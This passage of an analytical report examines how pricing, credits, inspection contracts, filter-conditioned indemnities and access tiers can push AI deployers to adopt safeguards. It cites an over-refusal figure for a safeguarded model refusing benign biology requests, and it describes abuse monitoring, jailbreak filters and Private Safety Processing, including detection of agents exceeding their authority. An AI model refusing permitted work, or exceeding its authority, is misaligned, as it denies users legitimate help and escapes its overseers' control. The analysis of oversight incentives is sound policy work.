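Developers are also starting to bundle evaluation tools with their platforms. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a company whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leaks. OpenAI planned to build this testing into its Frontier platform, along with records that a deployer could show to auditors. It said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. By Promptfoo's own count, reported in TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*, more than 350,000 developers had used the product and 130,000 of them were active each month.

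Promptfoo already had a free, open-source version, and promised to maintain it and to keep supporting models from many companies. A deployer can therefore run the same tests on another company's model, which makes it less dependent on one supplier. The tests still cost money, since each one sends prompts to a model that the deployer pays to use. The deployer also chooses the tests, and one that wants a good record can choose easy ones. A large number of users therefore shows that a free tool can spread widely, but is weak evidence of how much harm their testing prevents.

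### Credits for safety work and credits for customers

Credits are free or prepaid usage of a model. What they encourage depends on what a customer has to do to receive them.

OpenAI has run one scheme that rewards evaluation directly. Under *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, customers that share their evaluations with OpenAI get up to seven free evaluation runs a week. OpenAI said in an early announcement, quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI Evaluation is not free*, that it would use the shared evaluations to improve and evaluate its future models. This benefit can give OpenAI a reason to fund customers' evaluations even though it bears only a small share of the harm.

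The scheme rewards any kind of evaluation, not only safety evaluations. A shop that tests whether its product descriptions are catchy qualifies as easily as a hospital that tests for wrong doses. Customers could also get free outputs by presenting ordinary work as an evaluation, though a limit of seven runs a week restricts this.

The free runs also appear to be ending. OpenAI plans to make its Evals platform read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut it down on 30 November (*Deprecations*). In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo, a more portable tool that customers run on their own systems with their own access key, but mentions no replacement for the free runs.

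A second OpenAI scheme gives some customers free daily tokens if they share their inputs and outputs. They get up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts if they are in lower usage tiers. The free tokens don't cover evaluations or tool use, so the scheme rewards customers for sharing data rather than for safety work, and it leaves out the agent activity that developers most want to monitor.

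Neither scheme suits a hospital, because OpenAI excludes accounts with zero data retention from both and asks participants not to share sensitive or confidential information. The deployers that can take part are those with the least to hide or protect, which is the adverse selection described earlier. OpenAI may learn little from their tests about settings where a failure would hurt patients.

The largest credits are not tied to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* describes developers and cloud companies competing to sign up start-ups before they settle on another supplier. One founder had received competing offers totalling more than $3 million. OpenAI first offered companies in Y Combinator, a start-up programme, $2 million in credits in exchange for shares. Anthropic then raised its offer from $30,000 to $500,000, without asking for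 shares. OpenAI matched that and kept a further $1.5 million available to companies willing to give up shares. With about 800 companies a year in the programme, the two developers could hand out up to $800 million.

The Decoder mentions no safety condition on any of these offers. Adding one might involve little extra expense, since the developers already give the money away. For example, a developer could release half the credits only after a start-up had tested its product for prompt injection. But OpenAI dropped its condition about shares when a rival offered credits without it. A safety condition that takes up start-ups' time could be dropped for the same reason, unless it required very little effort or both developers imposed it.

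### Paying for a step that is hard to observe

A payer could reward results instead of the use of a tool, by giving the hospital group a bonus for each year without a serious incident. The chance of an incident-free year is 99% with monitoring and 98% without it, so monitoring raises the hospital group's expected payment by only 1% of the bonus. To close a gap of $150,000, the bonus would have to be $15 million, and the hospital group would collect it in 98 years out of 100 even without monitoring.

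*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) analyses how random inspections can reduce the payment needed to motivate an agent who works for a principal. In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to make and whether to take a costly safety step, and the principal can observe neither directly. The principal offers the agent a share of the reward from the work and can inspect with some probability before the reward arrives. An inspection reveals only whether the agent took the safety step. The agent receives nothing if it fails an inspection or if harm occurs.

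For a given level of effort, the agent takes the safety step if

T × [1 − (1 − α)(1 − β)] ≥ κ

T is the expected payment, κ is the cost of the safety step, α is the chance of harm without the step, and β is the chance of an inspection. The term in brackets is the chance that an agent loses its payment if it skips the step. Without inspections, this equals α. If harm is rare enough, even giving the agent the entire reward will not persuade it to take the step.

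In Fallah and Jordan's model the safety step removes the risk completely, while the hospital group's monitoring only halves it. Adjusting for this, the hospital group adopts the monitoring if the bonus multiplied by (0.01 + 0.98β) is at least $150,000. The bonus it needs falls quickly as inspections become more likely:

| Chance of inspection each year | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|
| 0% | $15 million |
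| 10% | $1.39 million |
| 25% | $588,000 |
| 50% | $300,000 |
| 100% | $152,000 |

The payer has to balance spending on bonuses against spending on inspectors. Fallah and Jordan prove that when inspections become more expensive, the best contract uses fewer of them and pays the agent more. When the safety step itself becomes more expensive, the payment also rises, but the chance of inspection may rise or fall, because the agent has more reason to cheat but also more to lose.

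With many agents, the principal may have too few inspectors to use the best contract for each. Fallah and Jordan treat this as a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each item is an agent paired with a possible chance of inspection. Its value is the principal's gain from that agent's contract, and its weight is the inspection time it uses. An algorithm works through the agents one by one and finds an allocation close to the best.

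The principal then has to assign the inspectors without sending two to the same agent. Suppose two inspectors must visit agents A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 60% and 80%. The first inspector visits A 60% of the time and B the other 40%. The second visits B 20% of the time, only when the first is at A, and visits C the other 80%. Each agent then faces the required chance of inspection, and none can predict whether it will be visited.

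Treating agents unequally is sometimes better, even when they are identical. In one of the paper's examples, giving one agent an extra 10 percentage points of inspection is worth more than giving two agents 5 points each. Fallah and Jordan also consider a group in which half the agents are expensive to inspect and the rest are cheap. If high enough payments could keep every agent compliant without inspections, the principal inspects none of the expensive half once the group is large enough. Those agents still take the safety step because the principal pays them more.

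If payments are larger for deployers that are harder to inspect, a deployer can profit from limiting inspection. A hospital has a good reason to use zero data retention, which keeps its records from the developer, but a deployer without such a reason could ask for the same arrangement in the hope of a larger payment. A payer could reduce the problem by accepting evidence that reveals little about the deployer's data, such as a signed log showing that the monitoring ran.

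The model also assumes that the principal regards harm as infinitely bad and so always wants to pay for safety. This fits a public body better than a developer that bears 20% of the harm and gains $100,000 from the monitoring. Even when inspection is certain, the smallest bonus in the table is more than such a developer would pay. Inspections make cheating harder, but they cannot make a deal worthwhile for both sides if the two together bear too little of the harm.

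### Fees that depend on results

Outcome-based pricing applies the same idea to the developer's fee, with the deployer as the principal, paying for a result such as a resolved complaint. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that this would give the developer a reason to supply a better model. Under the usual fees, they argue, a developer paid by the token has a reason to make its model wordy, and one paid by subscription has a reason to save computing at the expense of quality.

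PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) reported on 31 August that OpenAI had begun offering some major customers contracts under which they pay only when the AI performs. The article relays a story in The Information that cited a single source, and does not explain how the contracts define success. The Information's story also described contracts in which Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, charges according to how much its AI agents raise revenue or cut costs.

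Results are hard to attribute. Stripe, a payments company, warned in guidelines cited by PYMNTS that a sale might come from a marketing campaign or the season rather than from the software, and that customers could dispute who deserves the credit. The developer can claim sales that would have happened anyway, and the deployer can credit its own staff with improvements that the software caused. Safety results are even harder to attribute. If a hospital has fewer medication errors after adopting an AI system, better staffing may be the cause. If serious incidents happen only once every 50 or 100 years, no contract would last long enough to show whether the system made a difference.

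Measuring quality costs money too, but a customer can check only some of the answers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which a customer wants its provider to use the best of three models but cannot see which one produced an answer. The customer can observe an answer's length for free, but a proper quality check requires an expensive fourth model. Under the best contract, the customer checked only short answers, paying $0.47 if the answer passed, and paid $0.03 for a long answer without checking it. This contract was worth 14% more to the customer than the best simpler one. The probabilities came from existing data, so the experiment did not test whether a provider would pad its answers once length affected its pay.

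The main safety risk is in how a completed task is defined. Safeguards protect people partly by stopping tasks, and a developer paid per completed task earns nothing for the ones they stop. In SecureBio's tests, described earlier, the safeguarded Astra refused 37 more benign biology requests per thousand than its predecessor. At a hypothetical $2 per completed task, those refusals would cost the developer $74 per thousand benign requests. If the developer charged by the token instead, it would still earn something for the text the model processed before refusing.

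A penalty for harmful outcomes could restore the incentive, but it may have to be large. Suppose one in 200 of the tasks that a safeguard stops would have caused harm, and the customer would trace half of those harms to the developer. If stopping a task costs the developer $2, the safeguard is worthwhile only if the penalty is at least $2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.5) = $800 per traced harm. The penalty must be larger if harms are rarer or harder to trace. Some harms also appear long after the payment. In an example that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen take from Amazon's guidance, a company pays an AI recruiter for each candidate screened and each person hired, but unfair rejections may be discovered only years later, if at all.

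A deployer that pays by results pays nothing for a blocked task, so false alarms cost it less than they would under token fees, though its staff still have to finish the work. This should make deployers more willing to switch on strict filters of their own. It should also make developers less willing to build strict filters into the model, because they earn nothing when a task is blocked.

The contract could also count a correct refusal, or a case handed to a human for good reason, as a success. But if these outcomes earned the full fee, the developer could profit from a model that handed over every difficult case. The customer would have to pay less for these cases than for completed ones, and check a random sample to see whether the model was right to stop.

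## Indemnities that require the developer's safeguards

An indemnity is a contractual promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages for stated claims. A developer that indemnifies a deployer pays only after someone sues, so it can first check whether the deployer kept the safeguards on, and refuse to pay if they were off. If the check is accurate, a deployer that ignored the safeguards gains nothing from the promise. The developer also has few deployers to check, because most never face a claim. Discounts and bonuses, by contrast, mostly go to deployers in years when nothing goes wrong, whether or not they used the safeguards properly.

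### Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment

Some of Microsoft's customers feared that copyright owners would sue them for using text or code that a model had reproduced. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Microsoft's president, Smith, and its chief legal officer, Nowbar, promised that the company would defend customers against such lawsuits and pay any adverse judgment or settlement, provided the customers had used its built-in filters. Smith and Nowbar wrote that this requirement would create incentives to respect copyright. The promise at first applied to Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and Microsoft extended it to Azure OpenAI on 15 November 2023.

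In its Product Terms, Microsoft agrees to defend the customer against intellectual-property claims over a covered product's output. It also gives up any right to have the customer defend it against the same claims. Both parts depend on five conditions:

- The customer did not disable, evade or interfere with the product's filters or other safety systems.
- It does not use the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe someone's rights.
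- It has sufficient rights to the material it put into the model.
- The claim is not about a trademark.
- If the customer can configure the product's instructions or safety systems, it has carried out every measure on a published list.

A customer that fails one of these may have to pay for its own defence and for Microsoft's as well.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the required safeguards. Every application needs a system instruction (standing text that the model receives with each request) telling the model not to infringe copyright. Microsoft supplies a sample that customers can copy.

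The required filters depend on what the application does. An application for open-ended writing must block text that matches known protected material. An application that generates code must either block matching code or label it with its licence, and a customer that chooses labels must comply with the licence. Both kinds of application also need a filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to persuade the model to ignore its restrictions. Image generation, speech transcription and all other uses need no further filters. An application with several uses must meet the requirements for each.

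Some customers run the filters asynchronously for speed, so text reaches the user while the check is still under way. Since 21 May 2024, Microsoft has not covered text that the filter flags afterwards, and these customers bear that risk themselves.

The customer must also test its application for the reproduction of other people's content and deal with any significant, continuing reproduction it finds. It must keep a report of the results and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises. The customer can use red-teaming, systematic measurement or any equivalent method, so a hospital group could use Promptfoo, an outside tester or its own staff. The commitment therefore gives customers a reason to evaluate their applications, but not to buy the developer's evaluation service.

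Microsoft sets no minimum number of tests and no passing score, and the customer doesn't have to show anyone the report until there is a claim. This gives the customer a reason to test lightly. A thorough test costs more, may uncover a problem that the customer has to fix, and may later help a copyright owner argue that the customer should have known. But a light test is also risky, because Microsoft could reject it when there is a claim and the customer needs the cover.

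When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing product, customers have six months to comply. Requirements for a new service, feature, model or use can apply from launch. Keeping up with these changes takes staff time. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, explains that under the August 2026 wording, customers with configurable products have to follow the list of requirements even if they never change the default settings. Microsoft described this change as a clarification. SAMexpert also reported that Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, lost its designation as a covered product in June. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists another clarification of its AI terms in November.

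Finally, a customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it met every relevant requirement. It may have to prove which filters were on when the model wrote a disputed paragraph two years earlier. A deployer that wants to rely on the commitment therefore needs dated records of its settings, system instruction and tests.

One of the required filters targets jailbreaks, which can make a model give dangerous advice as well as recite a copyrighted novel. A customer that keeps this filter on to retain its copyright indemnity therefore also protects other people. Microsoft already applies default filters to nearly every Azure OpenAI model, so the condition's main effect is probably to discourage customers from loosening them.

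### How other developers word the condition

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, promise a similar indemnity to API and Enterprise customers. OpenAI withdraws it if the customer or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI does not list the features that count. The free moderation endpoint detects violence and harassment, not copied text, so it may not be relevant to a copyright claim, but customers can't be sure. The whole organisation could also lose its cover because of one careless end user.

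OpenAI also excludes output that someone modified or used in combination with another company's products. Most deployers build the model into products of their own, so a literal reading would exclude many of them. It would also penalise good practice, since a nurse who corrects a drafted message has modified the output. Anthropic has similar exclusions, but they apply only to the extent that the claim arises from the change or the combination.

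AWS indemnifies customers for the output of Amazon's own models and of some services built on AI. Customers lose the cover if they "fail to enable available filters and other tools" or disregard instructions. They must also keep enough records for AWS to judge whether they qualify. It is unclear from the terms whether "available" includes filters that cost extra. If it does, the deployer in the earlier pricing example would have to pay $15,000 a year to keep its cover. AWS treats other companies' models on its platform as third-party content, so a customer that uses one has to check that company's terms for any indemnity. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), AWS added three services to the indemnified list in August, two of them agents.

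Google's indemnity excludes a customer that "disregards, disables, or circumvents" filters, instructions or other tools for responsible use, according to an undated copy of the clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Google Cloud tells customers that the indemnity is based on the assumption that they follow responsible AI practices. The list that Google Cloud (2026) published in April covers generally available versions of its own models, such as Gemini. Earlier Google terms, quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, gave no indemnity for pre-release products, and OpenAI excludes its beta services. Customers therefore have no cover for the newest features, which they know least about.

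The indemnity in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* has no express condition about filters. It covers paid use that complies with Anthropic's terms and Usage Policy, and it extends to claims about the data Anthropic used for training. A customer that breaks the policy can lose the indemnity, but leaving an optional filter off would not obviously have that effect.

| Company | Safeguard condition | Does leaving an optional filter off forfeit cover? |
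|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (configurable products) | Use the listed instruction and filters, and evaluate the application | Yes, if the filter is on the list |
| OpenAI | Do not disable, ignore or fail to use relevant safety features | Yes, if the filter is relevant |
| AWS | Enable available filters and follow instructions | Yes, if the filter counts as available |
| Google, as quoted by Law Insider | Do not disregard, disable or circumvent filters and tools | Unclear |
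| Anthropic | Comply with the terms and the Usage Policy | Not expressly |

Microsoft's list is the easiest to act on, because a deployer can check each item. The vaguer conditions may lead a careful deployer to turn on every safeguard, or a sceptical one to assume that the developer will always find a reason to refuse a claim. Deployers can also get copyright cover from Anthropic without a filter condition, which limits how demanding other developers can make theirs.

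Smith and Nowbar announced the incentive without any figures on filter use. Even a high rate of use would be weak evidence that the incentive works, since many filters are on by default. Microsoft could learn more by comparing how many customers used the asynchronous filter before and after May 2024, when the company restricted their cover. Disputes over cover may also be hard to observe, because OpenAI and Anthropic send customer disputes to binding arbitration, which usually leaves no public judgment on what a phrase such as "relevant" safety features means.

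### Full cover for the hospital group

These indemnities would not help the hospital group in the earlier example, whose patients might receive wrong advice about medicines. Suppose instead that a developer promised to pay all the group's losses from such an incident if the group adopted the monitoring. The group bears 20% of the $50 million of harm, or $10 million.

Without monitoring, the group expects to lose 2% × $10 million = $200,000 a year. With monitoring and full cover, it expects to lose nothing, so the offer is worth $200,000. Half of that value comes from the lower chance of an incident, and half from the developer's promise to pay for the incidents that still happen. The monitoring costs $250,000, so the group still declines, although its shortfall drops from $150,000 to $50,000. If it accepted, the developer would expect to pay 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a year in claims, plus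 its own legal costs.

Together the two companies would lose $150,000 a year, the same amount as the original adoption gap. The indemnity moves money from the developer to the deployer but prevents no more harm than the monitoring does. Like a discount, it can benefit both companies only if together they bear enough of the harm.

Full cover does change who cares about the quality of the monitoring. Without cover, the group adopts the monitoring if p × r × L × s > c. With full cover, it does so if p × L × s > c. The second condition doesn't include r, the share of risk that the monitoring removes, so the group would accept useless monitoring as readily as good monitoring. The developer now pays for poor quality, because expected claims would rise from $100,000 to $180,000 if the monitoring removed only 10% of the risk instead of 50%. A developer that offers such cover therefore has a reason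 to improve its monitoring and less reason to exaggerate its benefits.

The calculation assumes that the group cares only about its average loss. A hospital group that could not survive a $10 million bill might pay more than $200,000 a year to remove a 2% chance of one, and if the protection were worth $250,000 a year to the group, it would break even on the offer. A developer with many customers can absorb an occasional incident more easily than one hospital can, though a fault in the model could cause incidents at many customers at once. But if an ordinary insurer sold the same protection for $220,000, the indemnity would be worth no more than $220,000 to the group.

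Doubts about the conditions also reduce the offer's value. If the hospital group sees only an even chance that the developer will accept its proof, the offer is worth $150,000 instead of $200,000.

The developer also has to consider which customers would accept. Without cover, a hospital group of this size adopts the monitoring if its yearly chance of an incident is above 5%. With full cover, that threshold falls to 2.5%, so the offer persuades the groups between these two levels. The second hospital group in the earlier example, with a 6% chance, would have bought the monitoring anyway. Covering it would cost the developer $300,000 a year in expected claims without any increase in safety.

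Conditional cover is more promising where compliance is cheap. Suppose meeting Microsoft's copyright conditions costs a company $20,000 a year, mostly for tests and record-keeping. If a copyright claim would cost it $2 million, the cover is worthwhile once the yearly chance of a claim exceeds 1%. The filters need little extra work from most customers, whereas the hospital group has to pay staff to answer alerts every day.

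### Care under full cover

Full cover also removes the hospital group's financial reason to prevent incidents. In the earlier example, lighter checking by nurses raised the chance of an incident from 1% to 1.5%, which cost the group $50,000 a year. Under full cover, lighter checking costs the group nothing, so it is worthwhile for the group if it saves any of the nurses' time. The developer's expected claims rise to $150,000, and patients and other outsiders bear another $200,000 a year in expected harm.

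The group would still have some reason to be careful under a real indemnity, because it would cover legal claims but not lost patients or a damaged reputation. The developer can leave more of the loss with the group by capping what it pays for each incident. The first two amounts in each row below assume that the nurses check carefully.

| Most the developer pays per incident | Value of the offer to the group | Developer's expected claims | Group's loss from lighter checking |
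|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| $2.5 million | $125,000 | $25,000 | $37,500 |
| $5 million | $150,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $10 million (full cover) | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A lower cap preserves more of the incentive to take care, but it makes the offer less attractive. None of the caps closes the gap, since the group needs $250,000.

Exclusions can do better. Suppose the developer pays in full unless the nurses failed to check the drafts properly. If the developer always discovers careless checking, a group that lets its nurses cut corners faces the whole expected loss of 1.5% × $10 million = $150,000. That is three times what carelessness would add to the group's expected losses without any indemnity. Even if the developer discovers carelessness in only one case out of three, the group has as much reason to be careful as it would without the indemnity.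 But it is much harder to prove how attentively a nurse read a message than that a filter was on.

The copyright indemnities limit liability through exclusions, and mostly have no caps. AWS exempts its indemnity from any damages cap in the customer's agreement, and Anthropic exempts its own from the general limits on liability. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI did the same for its output indemnity and promised not to reduce the protection materially without the customer's written consent. But customers lose their cover if they knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. AWS will not pay for claims that arise after the customer has received notice to stop using the output. AWS and Anthropic also control the legal defence, so a customer can't run up large legal bills at their expense.

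### Claims the indemnities leave out

The output indemnities of all five companies cover only intellectual-property claims. They do not cover claims by injured patients, job applicants who face discrimination or victims of fraud committed with the model. One likely reason is that the developer chose the training data and built the filters, so it can judge the copyright risk better than most customers can. The risk of injury depends much more on how each customer uses the model, so covering it fully would create more moral hazard.

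The difference is clearest in healthcare. AWS's indemnity covers HealthScribe, which drafts clinical notes. AWS would defend a hospital against a publisher if a note contained a passage from a medical textbook, but not against a claim over a wrong dose in the note, because it leaves liability for clinical use with the customer. OpenAI's output indemnity also covers ChatGPT for Healthcare, while OpenAI tells clinicians in its terms to verify the information and not to rely mainly on the output.

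A hospital could try to recover its losses from the developer without an indemnity, but the contracts limit the amount. Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement generally cap liability outside the indemnities at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital group that spent $500,000 a year on the model could then recover at most 5% of a $10 million loss. It would first need a valid claim, and neither company guarantees accurate output.

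Some indemnities instead require the customer to compensate the provider. Microsoft's Product Terms define "High-Risk Use" as use in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury or physical or environmental damage. The customer must compensate Microsoft without limit for claims that arise from such use, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to the applications they build. Anthropic requires customers to indemnify it for claims related to use that breaks its Usage Policy, including misuse by the customer's own users.

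Such a clause can strengthen the deployer's reason to adopt monitoring. Suppose, as in the discount example, that monitoring saves the developer $100,000 a year, all of it in the cost of lawsuits over injured patients. If the hospital group has to pay those claims instead, its own benefit from monitoring rises from $100,000 to $200,000. That is as much as full cover would offer it, at no cost to the developer. But the benefit is still less than the $250,000 cost of monitoring, and the developer no longer has any reason of its own to offer a discount. The group might also respond to the clause by using the model less or choosing a supplier with milder terms.

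## Access to stronger models in return for monitoring

A developer can also reserve its strongest model, or a version that refuses fewer requests, for customers who accept identity checks, monitoring or data retention. Customers who decline can usually still buy the developer's other models. How valuable this reward is to a customer depends on what the customer can do if it refuses the deal.

### What access is worth

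Suppose the hospital group in the earlier example values a developer's new model at $600,000 a year after fees, and the best alternative without monitoring at $400,000. Access to the new model is then worth an extra $200,000 a year to the group. This is more than the $150,000 reward it needs to adopt the monitoring, so it agrees to be monitored in return for access.

The developer pays the group nothing, but it gives up the chance to charge more. It could raise its price by up to $200,000 before the group left, but the condition reduces that limit to $50,000 because the monitoring leaves the group $150,000 worse off. If the developer bears 20% of the harm from an incident, as before, the monitoring also saves it $100,000. It therefore gains $150,000 in total with the condition, compared with $200,000 without it.

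Like a discount, requiring monitoring in return for access is worthwhile for the developer only if the developer and deployer together bear at least half the harm. This may be why the clearest examples involve models that could assist serious cyberattacks, where one customer's misuse could badly damage the developer.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI unveiled Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products, in May 2026 and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. Ordinary safeguards can obstruct security teams, because a defender checking whether a flaw is dangerous may ask for much the same help as an attacker. Daybreak gives approved customers what OpenAI calls "reduced refusals".

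| Access level | What it adds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; ordinary safeguards apply | The usual terms |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Approval after an identity or business check |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval, and single sign-on for staff |
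| GPT-6 Cyber | A more restricted specialist model | Red approval, a further approval for the model and, by default, a list of permitted network addresses for API use |

A company applies by filling in a form. Persona, an identity-checking firm, then verifies the business, and OpenAI reviews whether the company is suitable. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that the new access stays off until an administrator enables it for particular staff or projects.

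Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. They need a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key for signing in. OpenAI can withdraw approval from someone who turns off the required account security, who then has to verify their identity again and reapply. This gives users a continuing reason to keep the protection on, which a discount they had already spent would not.

According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, use of Daybreak is subject to monitoring. OpenAI's guides distinguish the tiers mainly by vetting and account security, and don't set out a separate level of monitoring for Blue and Red. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for all API customers for up to 30 days, and these logs can include prompts and responses. Daybreak approval doesn't change this default or grant zero data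 retention. The guides add a monitoring condition only for GPT-6 Cyber, where projects with zero data retention generally have to use Private Safety Processing, described below.

Daybreak therefore helps OpenAI more by identifying organisations than by adding surveillance. This makes the existing monitoring more useful, because OpenAI knows which organisation is behind the traffic and what work it said it would do.

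OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported on 3 September that thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme. It did not include the number of applicants OpenAI had rejected or the number of customers who had chosen not to apply. The figure shows that many organisations will accept vetting, but not how many did so because of the reward.

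In the same announcement, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, which it wanted customers to use within six months. Water and electricity companies, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software have priority. For eligible government bodies, OpenAI also cut the monthly licence fee from $15 per user to zero and halved usage charges, but Red remains at standard commercial prices. These subsidies help organisations that want the stronger tools but can't afford them. OpenAI did not explain how it values the subsidised access. If it uses list prices, the commitment costs it less than $1 billion.

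Customers may use Daybreak only for internal security work and may not build it into products for outside users. A hospital's security team could use it to find weaknesses in the hospital's own network, but the hospital couldn't use it to run a service for patients. Monitoring for cyber misuse also wouldn't detect a wrong dose in a drafted message. By offering access, a developer can get a deployer to accept the checks the developer cares about, but this doesn't change the deployer's reasons for skipping clinical tests.

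### Data retention as the price of access

Anthropic makes data retention a condition of using its strongest models. By default, prompts and responses are kept for at least 30 days, including when a customer uses the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models covered by this condition: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are open only to approved partners. Anthropic added the 5.2 versions on 9 November 2026. Customers with zero data retention can keep it on older models.

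Anthropic stores text from its Covered Models because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. Automated systems check the stored text, and by default no employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can look at flagged text, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

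Many customers bound by confidentiality could not easily accept this. If a bank lets another company hold sensitive data, it has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Law firms and drug companies may also have to control who sees privileged documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded that they objected to who would do the review rather than to review itself.

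Stored data can also end up in court. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes retention by the provider as awkward for European customers to approve under the EU's data protection law.

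The burden this condition places on customers also depends on how long the developer keeps their data. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without showing that this had to be 30 days. If the developer could catch nearly as much misuse by keeping data for 10 days, the other 20 would expose customers' data for little benefit.

Microsoft has offered customers of its Azure OpenAI service a different exchange, in which they can be exempted from its abuse monitoring if they take on that work themselves. According to a reply on the Microsoft Learn forum from June 2025 or earlier, the application form required customers to confirm that they had their own filters, detailed logs, access controls, staff training and an incident plan, and to accept responsibility for detecting and managing misuse. The reply is not an official statement of Microsoft's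 rules, but a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* also required customers to test their applications, limit inputs and outputs, and stay within the uses they had declared.

Once Microsoft approves such a request, it keeps the customer's content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, according to a later reply on Microsoft Learn. This arrangement suits a large bank that already has a security team. A small clinic would struggle to confirm all this honestly and might be tempted to confirm it falsely.

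### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor customers without reading their data. OpenAI's existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately, while Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions. According to The Next Web, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, and later asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

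The system works in four steps:

1. The customer's prompts and responses go into storage that the customer controls, or into encrypted storage on OpenAI's infrastructure.
2. Automated systems scan this content for signs of misuse, or of an agent that exceeds its authority.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with its category and severity, but no prompts or responses. The customer receives the full alert.
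4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose what to share with OpenAI.

The one exception to zero data retention is that OpenAI keeps images for manual review when its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material.

Anthropic responded to its customers' objections with a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The main arrangements now compare as follows.

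| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Automated systems and the customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Automated systems; OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for content its classifiers flag | Automated systems and OpenAI's reviewers |
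| Anthropic, default for its strongest models | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Automated systems; approved reviewers in limited cases |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses | Automated systems and the customer's staff |

OpenAI's customers can't always choose among its three arrangements. The company can withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice, and move those customers to Private Retention. It can also impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can still process patient data under Private Retention or Safety Retention, on the endpoints the agreement covers.

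Private monitoring can make the exchange acceptable to a deployer that would otherwise refuse it. Suppose the hospital group's $250,000 monitoring cost excludes the expense of letting the developer keep patients' messages, which would add $120,000 a year for legal work, new contracts and notices to patients. The group gains $100,000 from monitoring, so it would need access worth at least $270,000. If it could keep the messages in its own storage for an extra $30,000 instead, it would need $180,000. It would then accept access worth $200,000, which it would have refused if the developer kept the messages.

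The $30,000 would have to cover staff for the alert queue as well as data storage and transfer. Anthropic doesn't charge for its safeguards, but a customer that keeps the data in its own cloud account pays the cloud provider's fees. In CBINEWS's report on the preview of OpenAI's system, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia likewise argued that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer instead of removing it.

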